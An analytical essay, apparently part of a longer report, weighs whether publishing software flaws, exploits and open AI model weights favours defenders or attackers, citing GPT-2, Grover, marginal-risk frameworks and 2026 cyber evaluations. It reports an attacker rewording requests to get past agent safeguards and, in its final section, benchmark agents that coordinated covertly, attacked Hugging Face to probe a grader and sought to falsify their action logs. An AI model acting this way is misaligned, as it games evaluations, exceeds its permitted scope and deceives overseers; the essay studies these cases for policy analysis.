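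These judgements come from experience, and each man's experience is partial. Fussell sees clients who can afford a red team, while Bejtlich spent years at a company that victims call after a break-in. In 2022, researchers presented a pilot study of practitioners' views at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. A larger survey could show whether small organisations ever use what researchers publish, as daniel-infosec proposed in 2019. We still would not know how many attacks would have happened without the tools.

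### A separate answer for flaws, exploits and tools

The case for publishing flaws is good. Makers patched sooner once a flaw was public, old flaws became rarer in the mature software that researchers have followed most closely, and EternalBlue showed the harm that years of silence can do. The benefit of any single disclosure is probably modest, as RAND's researchers concluded. Most of the gain remains if the researcher tells the maker first and publishes after a patch or a deadline, so the evidence supports coordinated disclosure more than publishing everything at once.

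Whether publishing a working exploit helps defenders overall depends on timing and on who runs the software. Publishing one soon after the patch probably helps organisations that patch within weeks and harms those that take months or never patch, but nobody has measured the two effects well enough to tell which is larger. A delay reduces the harm without much disadvantage to most defenders, who can often check their systems in other ways in the meantime. When a maker refuses to accept that a flaw is real, working code may be the only way to get it to act. Firesheep seems to have had this effect on some large websites.

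The case for public release is weakest for packaged tools used after a break-in. Intruders demonstrably use them, no single patch stops them, and the defensive gains mostly went to organisations that had staff to write detection rules or could buy the right edition of Windows. Those gains have spread as Microsoft turned on protections by default. The tools have probably been a net benefit to organisations with capable security teams. For hospitals, schools and small firms, the evidence leans towards a net loss in the years before those protections arrived, although it is too thin to put a number on. Fuzzers, which are not in this group, have given defenders the clearest gain from any public tool.

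## What is the argument from software security to open AI models?

People who want AI developers to publish model weights often appeal to the history of computer security. Their full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Attackers will get the capability anyway, by building it, buying it or stealing it.
2. Defenders can use the same capability to find weaknesses before attackers do.
3. Fixes exist for the weaknesses that defenders find.
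4. The fixes spread to the people who need them.
5. Therefore, open release favours defence.

If attackers would have the capability anyway, publishing it does little harm. Defenders gain from publication by using the capability, finding a fix and getting the fix to everyone at risk, and they gain nothing if they fail completely at any of these steps.

Each premise can be partly true, so the conclusion depends on how true each one is. In the hypothetical Heron calculation, publishing an exploit helped only when it prevented more break-ins than the extra attackers caused.

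The same comparison works for an AI model. Suppose that release leads defenders to examine a share d of the weaknesses that the model helps attackers use, that a share f of those have a fix, and that each fix reaches a share r of the people at risk. Defenders then prevent d × f × r of the harm. If a share s of the attackers would have had the capability anyway, release helps when

d × f × r > 1 − s.

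With invented values of 80% for d, 90% for f and 80% for r, defenders prevent about 58% of the harm, which outweighs a 30% share of new attackers. If only one weakness in five has a fix, they prevent about 13%, and release does more harm than good. The formula overstates the harm if the new attackers are less skilled than existing ones, and it overstates the benefit if defenders would have found some fixes without the release.

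### GPT-2 and Grover

The argument reached AI research in 2019, when the worry was that models could write believable text. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation and automated spam among the possible misuses. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller version with a technical paper, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

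OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few organisations would do so at first and that the delay would give researchers time to discuss the risks. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

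Other researchers thought that withholding models would leave defenders unprepared. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, publication and date. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2. Human raters trusted Grover's rewrites of articles from propaganda websites slightly more than the originals (2.42 against 2.19 on a three-point scale).

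Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. The researchers gave several models 5,000 examples of Grover's writing and tested how well they could tell its articles from human ones. Grover was right 92% of the time, and the next best model was right 73% of the time. The researchers concluded that releasing strong generators was important for defence.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers argued that researchers needed the model's weights because security specialists prepare defences by studying the attacks an adversary might use. He also thought the models of the time could do little damage, since they wrote long articles badly and needed a lot of human direction. A serious adversary could also train its own, because the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. His team published the smaller models and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams after checking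 each applicant. He called this vetting "far from ideal", partly because his team had written the rules alone, and the team published the largest model some months later.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then replicated GPT-2. They had no experience with language models and put the cost of the computing at about $50,000. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that so many people could do the same that OpenAI's delay protected nobody. However, the students had adapted Grover's published code, and Google had donated the computing. Attackers could get such a model partly because other researchers had already published most of what they needed, so the premise that attackers will get a capability anyway depends partly on publication.

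Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced how these researchers borrowed from computer security. Gokaslan told them that researchers who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying for several. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he published his own team's model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in security research.

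Grover's 92% detection accuracy is weaker support for release than it appears. The detector started from an earlier stage of the same training run as the generator, so it was tested on text from a closely related model, though Zellers reported that it also detected GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any. A larger problem is that the test used equal numbers of human and machine articles. If only 1% of a million articles were machine-written and the detector were right 92% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 9,200 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 79,200 real articles, so only about one flagged article in ten would be fake.

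Attackers can use a public detector too. The Grover paper found that when the generator's articles were run through the detector, those that passed were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. By then it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Both sides could cite this. It fits Zellers' view that the models of 2019 could do little harm, but most people had not had access to the full model until then, so the result doesn't show what an immediate release would have done.

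### The argument in 2026

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave a fuller version of the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unexpected abilities justify extraordinary government controls on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is fuzzers, which became core defensive tools largely with funding from the organisations that defend computer systems. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with rewards for reporting flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching, while computers stayed open to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful, and they do not expect the one with AI to be smooth by default.

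They also argue that restriction would not last. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they think other states can match the leading models within months. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. They warn that real enforcement for AI would mean licensing which models companies can release and restricting open weights.

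If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restriction fails, governments should prepare for misuse even if open release favours attackers. Their argument supports resilience, but only indirectly supports the claim that openness strengthens defenders. It also doesn't settle how much a few months' head start would help defenders. Software makers were already fixing the flaws Project Zero reported in under two months on average, so defenders who get a new model a few months before everyone else could fix many of the flaws it can find, though users would still have to install the patches. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

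*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that safeguards inside models will probably achieve little. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user is advertising a product or tricking an employee into giving up a password. The essay recommends putting the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. If developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, defenders lose that help while determined adversaries train their own.

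Their support for open models is conditional. They say policies such as open release will help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now, they advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. They also say automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, and restrictions would be counterproductive unless that changes.

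The technology companies' open letter of 24 July 2026 makes a less guarded case. Its signatories argue that open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They claim that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights let many teams find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. Much of the letter concerns competition and lower costs, which could justify open weights even if releasing them did not improve security.

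The signatories concede that modified models are "difficult to trace or reverse" after release. This undercuts their comparison with open-source software. When strangers find a mistake in an open-source mail server, its developers can send every user a corrected version, and honest users want it. The developer of an open model can also publish a safer version after someone finds that the model will help with an attack, but attackers will keep the old one. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this point in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* and noted that safety updates to AI models often remove abilities, so some honest users also have a reason to refuse them.

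Amodei replied within days on behalf of Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter on competition and customers' control over their own systems, but rejected its assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a counterexample. To settle the question with evidence, he wanted developers to be required to safety-test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

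Tests before release, of the kind Amodei proposes, would measure a model's danger better than its defensive benefit. They can show what the model would help an attacker do, but they show much less about whether hospitals will install patches or whether small firms will use the model to check their own systems.

Both sides have commercial interests. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) now lists more than 250 signatories, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers to run them. Many smaller signatories build products on models that they did not pay to train. OpenAI, which withheld GPT-2 in 2019, also signed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones. Amodei also wants the government to limit chip sales to China and stop companies from copying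 American models by training on their outputs, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. He responded to the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business by saying that shielding American AI companies from competition had never been his goal. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not show which side is right.

### Which conditions make publication help defenders?

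Shevlane and Dafoe tried to replace the analogy with a list of factors that people could check in any field. They drew on a 2004 model by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared open-source software with military secrets. Swire argued that publishing code helps defenders because software flaws are hard to hide and public knowledge of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it. But an army that publishes the locations of its land mines loses their protection and learns almost nothing useful from outsiders.

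The first question in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is how much attackers gain from publication. They may already have the knowledge, having discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. If they don't, their gain depends on whether they can understand and apply what researchers publish, and on whether it is enough for an attack or only part of what they need. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, as when they study a detector to evade it.

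Under the framework, publication also helps defenders less if they already know of the weakness or lack the skill to use what they learn. It helps them more if it draws many extra people into looking for a solution. A solution must exist, which is less likely when the weakness is fundamental to how a system works. The solution must then reach people without too much expense or effort. A website's owner can fix a flaw centrally, but changing locks or habits can require millions of people to act.

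Locks are one of their examples. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that only giving up master keys would completely prevent the attack. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the customs of his field, where makers can usually issue a patch, but to fix this flaw, building managers all over the world would have had to replace locks by hand.

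The table applies the four main factors to Heron's flaw and to the weights of a capable AI model.

| Factor | Heron's flaw | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Possession without publication | Likely, since attackers can find the flaw themselves or rebuild the exploit from the patch | Few attackers could pay to train a leading model, but many can use older open models or hosted services |
| Ability to use the knowledge | Depends on the form, from an advisory that needs an expert to a module that needs almost no skill | Users can ask for help in plain language, but need expensive machines for the largest models |
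| Availability of a fix | A patch usually removes the flaw completely | The same for software flaws that the model finds, but often only a partial fix for weaknesses in the model itself |
| Cost of spreading the fix | Low with automatic updates, high where each owner has to act | The same for software flaws, but the developer cannot update copies that attackers keep |

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe considered this a reasonable argument for doing so once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. They doubted that the factors would favor publishing AI research as strongly, mainly because AI can imitate people, and habits such as trusting a familiar voice can't be patched. They also expected large technology companies to discover many of the defensive insights themselves, which reduces what those companies gain from publication. They tentatively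 concluded that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They left out non-security benefits, such as faster science and economic growth, which could still justify publication.

Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence and Shevlane and Dafoe's doubt partly concern different harms. Fuzzers are good evidence about AI models that find mistakes in code, because developers can patch those mistakes. Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking mostly about deception. Both pairs could be right about their own examples, but a developer that publishes a general model's weights releases all the model's abilities at once, so it cannot release the ability to repair Heron without also releasing the ability to impersonate Heron's administrator.

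Seger and colleagues also describe a risk that the framework can miss because it focuses on a single publication. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Publishing one developer's weights can therefore reveal weaknesses in another's products. As with a software flaw, whether this helps the other developers or attackers depends on whether those developers can fix the weakness.

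### Who gains most from a release

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply what they read but could not have discovered it alone. The least able attackers gain nothing because they cannot use the knowledge, and the most able gain little because they would have had it anyway. For Heron, these attackers might include a gang that can run and adapt a published script but can't work out the flaw from the patch.

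The size of the zone depends on what researchers publish. A theory that only a few of the world's best scientists could have devised extends it upwards to skilled people who would not have found the theory independently. An exploit that works at the press of a button extends it downwards to people with hardly any skill, as a Metasploit module does for one flaw.

An AI developer can release a paper, code or model weights, and each helps different groups. A paper mostly helps capable groups that lacked the central idea. Code helps groups that would struggle to write it, and weights help those that cannot afford the training. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe described money as the barrier that published weights remove. That barrier has grown from the $35,000 it cost to train Grover to the hundreds of millions of dollars it now costs to train a leading model.

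An open model may widen the zone of attackers who gain from release. At the upper end, even skilled criminal groups cannot train a leading model, so release gives them something new. At the lower end, a model can explain an exploit, correct a user's errors and write the missing parts, which a published paper cannot do. Computing costs narrow the zone again, because someone who cannot afford to run the largest models gains only from smaller ones. This is an inference from the framework, and how far it holds depends on what open models can do.

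Supporters of openness have good reason to stress that the zone also applies to defenders. A small security company that can adapt a model but can't train one gains a great deal from open weights. Open weights also helped Hugging Face a great deal when hosted models refused to read its attack log. A school with one part-time technician may be below the zone, unless someone turns the model into a product that works without expert help.

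### Marginal risk and small steps

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework asks whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test of marginal risk instead. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
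3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as targeted scam emails and disinformation. They found six incomplete but did not conclude that those six were wrong. A study finding that a model can write a convincing scam email doesn't show how many more people will lose money, because scammers already write such emails and filters already stop many of them.

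The researchers also assessed two cases themselves. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The researchers judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users were adapting open image models to depict particular people, the models could run on a phone, and there were several documented cases of harm. Withdrawing the models was not feasible, so the researchers recommended action against specially adapted models and the sites that spread the images.

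The low rating for software flaws depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance. AI agents have since found zero-days, so anyone applying the test now would need new evidence for the fourth step and would have to recheck those assumptions. The researchers wrote that marginal risk would change as models and defences did. They also warned that the test does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model.

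The added risk also depends on the point of comparison. A new open model that writes exploits may add a lot of risk compared with fuzzers, less compared with a hosted model that criminals sometimes trick into helping them, and almost none compared with an open model released a month earlier. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines and ask analysts to say which one they use. They also warn that a hosted model isn't necessarily safe, because its safeguards can fail.

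If the baseline moves with each release, many small increases in risk can add up, an objection that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises. For example, if each new open model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, and developers treat a 5% increase as acceptable, every release passes, but the risk has risen by 63% after ten releases.

GPT-2's staged release is a small example of this reasoning. Respondents to a survey by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of text from three versions, from smallest to largest, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI wrote that the last increase, 0.19, seemed low and made it more inclined to release the largest model. The increase from the smallest of the three to the largest was 0.84. Larger models from other developers had also appeared by then, which made withholding the last version seem even less useful.

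Shevlane and Dafoe had proposed a rule against this kind of reasoning. Researchers often say that publishing does little harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because earlier work already contains most of it. Under the proposed rule, researchers would set aside both considerations and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Their rule puts a developer at a disadvantage if no one else follows it. If nine companies release similar models, the tenth loses customers and influence by holding back and prevents almost no misuse. But if all ten release their models for this reason, the total risk rises, even though each can correctly say that its own release made little difference.

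Governments could avoid the moving baseline by comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date. This would measure the accumulated increase in risk, but it would also attribute risk added by earlier developers to the latest one, and it would need adjusting for improvements in defences since that date. The moving baseline is reasonable for a company assessing what its own release will change, but a government rule for all developers covers the whole series of releases, so it needs the fixed baseline.

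## How does a general AI model differ from a single attack tool?

Metasploit has been public since 2003 and already does much of an attacker's work, so it is a natural baseline for judging what an open-weight AI model adds. The table compares an exploit framework like Metasploit with an open-weight model that can write exploits.

| Property | Exploit framework | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Break-ins for which someone has written a module, and control of the machine afterwards | Many kinds of work, from finding flaws to writing a scam email |
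| Skill the user must supply | Choose a module and a target, and know what to do when the module fails | Describe the goal in plain language, with more skill needed for hard targets |
| Ability to produce something new | None until a contributor writes a module | Can write new exploits, but often fails |
| Stable form for detection rules | The same code in every copy, unless an attacker alters it | Different code each time, though the attack may need the same steps |
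| Control after release | None over copies, but patches disable the modules one by one | None over copies, and no patch disables the model |

Two of these differences are smaller than they may look. Frameworks like Metasploit also replaced skill, since they let people run exploits they might never have been able to write. And Rapid7 can't recall downloaded copies of Metasploit, just as AI developers can't recall downloaded weights.

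### Range of tasks

A criminal who breaks into a mail server with Metasploit still has to read the stolen mail, decide which messages are worth money and write the threat to the victim. A general AI model can help with the break-in and each of these later steps, and also with tasks unrelated to computers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

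This breadth makes a model harder to assess before release. Someone who writes a Metasploit module knows which product it attacks, but a model's developer has to test separately for each kind of misuse that someone has thought of. A reassuring result in one field is weak evidence about another, and AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about a model's other abilities.

### AI that operates existing tools

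An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. It can run any tool that the attacker already has. To attack Heron, an agent might run a scanner, identify the server's version and pick a Metasploit module. If the module failed, the agent could read the error message and try something else.

In August 2025 Anthropic described an attacker who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, for much of an extortion campaign. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, which staff use to connect to a company's network from outside, and wrote more scanning programs. It could also keep track of stolen credentials and use them to move through a network.

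This kind of automation predates AI models. MITRE's Caldera used the results of one step in the next, but it worked through a list of techniques that a person had chosen in advance, whereas an AI agent can depart from such a list.

Paul Litvak advised developers to make their tools more complicated, hoping this would hinder attackers. Agents may also weaken that barrier, because they can read the manual for the attacker.

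This affects estimates of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit. That reasoning treats the old tools as substitutes for a model. If a model also lets more people use the old tools, the many public attack tools increase the risk the model adds.

### The skill a user must supply

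The clearest evidence about skill comes from the files of an attacker who had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) summarises what they found in the records of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

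The attacker did almost all of the hacking through Claude. He often gave instructions as vague as "recon this" and left the agent to find exposed services, identify possible flaws, write exploit code and collect the data. For each successful target, Claude also wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies but don't confirm that he made any money.

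He told the agents he was doing authorised red-team work or security research. Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data. He got past most of them by rewording the request. OALABS concluded that the agents supplied much of the structure and technical work he appeared to lack. He was also inexperienced at hiding his identity, and once asked Claude to improve a CV that contained his full name.

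These logs are better evidence than a count of tools found in malware. A trace of Mimikatz shows that a group used it but not whether the group needed it, while the logs show who did each part of the work. But the logs come from one attacker and don't show how well defended the 14 companies were, so a patient beginner with Metasploit might have broken into some of them.

Anthropic (2026) reports a similar pattern among people it caught misusing its models. A hacktivist, several individuals seeking money and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It doesn't say how it estimated the number of operators, and it may be counting attempts that a less capable person would also have made, though less efficiently.

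With Metasploit, a beginner did not need to write an exploit but got stuck when the module did not fit the target. An AI agent can often continue from that point.

### Writing new exploits

Metasploit can't exploit a flaw until somebody writes a module for it, whereas a model can try to write the exploit itself. Criminals appear to have used this ability already. Cognyte's *A First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Detected in the Wild* reports that Google's threat researchers concluded an unidentified criminal group had used AI to generate a zero-day exploit. The researchers inferred this from signs in the code, which is weaker evidence than a log of the group's session with the AI.

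Tests give a better idea of what open models can do. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It measured the gap by finding the closed model that each open model matched and counting the months between their releases.

One part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could attempt to those that normally take ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

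The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. The four-to-seven-month estimate therefore fits the best open model better than open models in general.

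AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer such tests and no one was defending the networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

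AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and two evaluations in September found that it had come close. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Some of those American models were available only to vetted users.

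The second evaluation was Anthropic's own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits without human help. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. When Anthropic used the same benchmark in May, Mythos Preview completed exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model completed any under the same conditions.

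Anthropic also ran a harder in-house test on 100 tasks taken from open-source projects. GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other popular open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero. At the time of the test, then, GLM-5.3 was the only one of these open models with this ability.

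Anthropic stands to benefit from a finding that a free rival model is dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai, is considering a stock market listing and has been asking for regulation. However, its capability results broadly match CAISI's, and Z.ai itself presented the model's hacking ability as a selling point.

However, the comparison with Mythos Preview makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, by then. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78.0%. These scores are higher than the success rates above, apparently because they give credit for partial progress toward an exploit. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least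 once. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different test.

GLM-5.3 is also much less reliable than a good framework module, since it failed in 360 of its 410 attempts. An attacker can simply try again. If every attempt had an independent 12.2% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

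1 − (1 − 0.122)¹⁰ ≈ 73%.

The true figure is probably lower, because some flaws are much harder than others and repeated attempts on a hard one may all fail.

One of Anthropic's researchers spent less than an hour over the course of a day while GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. The specialists in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a finished exploit. The tasks were different, and a professional who knows which flaws to combine can do more in 20 minutes than a beginner can. The experiment shows that a model can save experts a great deal of time, but it is weaker evidence that a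 model can replace them.

Benchmark scores also don't translate directly into attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the argument that GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe even though the model does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is only mildly reassuring about open models, because OpenAI can block dangerous requests to GPT-5.5.

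### What detection rules can recognise

Public tools tend to leave the same traces wherever attackers use them. *Open Directory Stages NGINX Rift and Ghost CMS Exploits* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes an exploit script that investigators found on an attacker's server. They searched for its hash, a short fingerprint that identical copies of a file share, and found that seven other machines had used the same file within 30 days.

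The script's fixed memory addresses worked only on a particular test machine with a standard protection turned off, and none of the attacker's recorded attempts on live targets succeeded. Someone with a capable model could ask it to adapt the script to each target. Every adapted file would have a different fingerprint, so the search that found the seven machines would find none of them.

Attackers could already alter or disguise their tools by hand or with other software. One espionage group rewrote Mimikatz as Wrapikatz, and criminals used Shellter to disguise their programs. A general AI model makes such changes easier, so rules that detect a tool's code become less useful. Rules that detect what an attack must do, such as CIS's rule for spotting a false domain controller, work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the program. Defenders have no such rule for an attack that nobody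 has seen before.

Defenders are also unlikely to see the model itself, which runs on the attacker's machines or on a provider's. Attackers become harder to identify, too. Public tools let capable state groups pass for ordinary criminals, and AI models can now make minor criminals look like capable groups. Anthropic's investigators write that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

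### Control after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up the controls that AISI lists for hosted models, such as monitoring requests and banning users. CAISI points out that users can also remove the safeguards built into an open model.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and planned to reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. It also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, and this record may help defenders more than the delay did. Vetting can control who uses the features on Z.ai's own service, but not what people do with weights they have downloaded.

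The OALABS case makes the contrast between open and closed models less sharp, because the attacker used closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, whose providers had every means of control that AISI lists. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped him either, since he had taken his copy of Claude Code from a software developer whose machine he had hacked, and he had other stolen copies in reserve. The owner of the hacked server revealed the sessions, not Anthropic or OpenAI.

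His case seems to be typical. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs that hackers had left exposed online and found that hackers of all skill levels were working mostly with closed models. The method probably exaggerates the share of closed models. Talos explains that cloud-based models leave logs on the machines where people use them, and it collected files from applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Attackers who run an open model on their own hardware would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

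Open weights do make a difference. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on its simulated network, so an attacker could probably now run a similar campaign on a model that nobody can switch off. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* makes much the same point, naming Kimi as a less restrictive alternative. A provider can also correct its mistakes. Anthropic's testers report that simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards, including a cover story like the OALABS attacker's, did not work on current Claude models. If so, Anthropic has fixed a weakness of Opus 4.5 for all its customers at once. Z.ai can fix such weaknesses in its next model, but attackers can keep using the old one.

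The difference is greatest for abilities that a provider has kept from the public altogether. Ordinary criminals could not use Mythos Preview unless they stole a partner's access. Less than five months after its announcement, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model that did about as well on ExploitBench.

Some attackers also value the privacy of open weights, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its attack log. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, installed free programs on its attack servers for running AI models offline. The researchers who found the programs judged that the group was still learning and gathering knowledge. No AI company could have noticed, because models run offline send no data to one.

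A framework's modules become less useful as users install patches. A model does not become outdated in the same way, but it will find fewer targets in up-to-date software once defenders have used it and its successors to find and fix the flaws it can detect.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Someone has to aim a Metasploit module at a target, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit-writing tasks, and had meant each agent to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

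Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also investigated, found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. The attack grew out of this shared work. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the program that scored the agents' results worked, not to steal the answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly assumed that the program would check how they had solved each task.

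The earlier WannaCry program also found its own victims, spreading to hundreds of thousands of computers that nobody had selected. But it repeated one method, and registering a single web address was enough to slow it down. OpenAI's agents divided up the work and shared what they had learned, so blocking one method would not necessarily have stopped them.

These agents were closed models running on a large company's computers, and the attack is not evidence that today's open models would behave the same way. However, Irregular saw GLM-5.3 break the rules of a test by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception or evasion by agents built on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control.

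The attack took place between 11 and 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but even OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI could then act against all of them because it ran them. If agents built on an open model did the same from rented or hacked computers, investigators would first have to find each machine, as the police did with the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.
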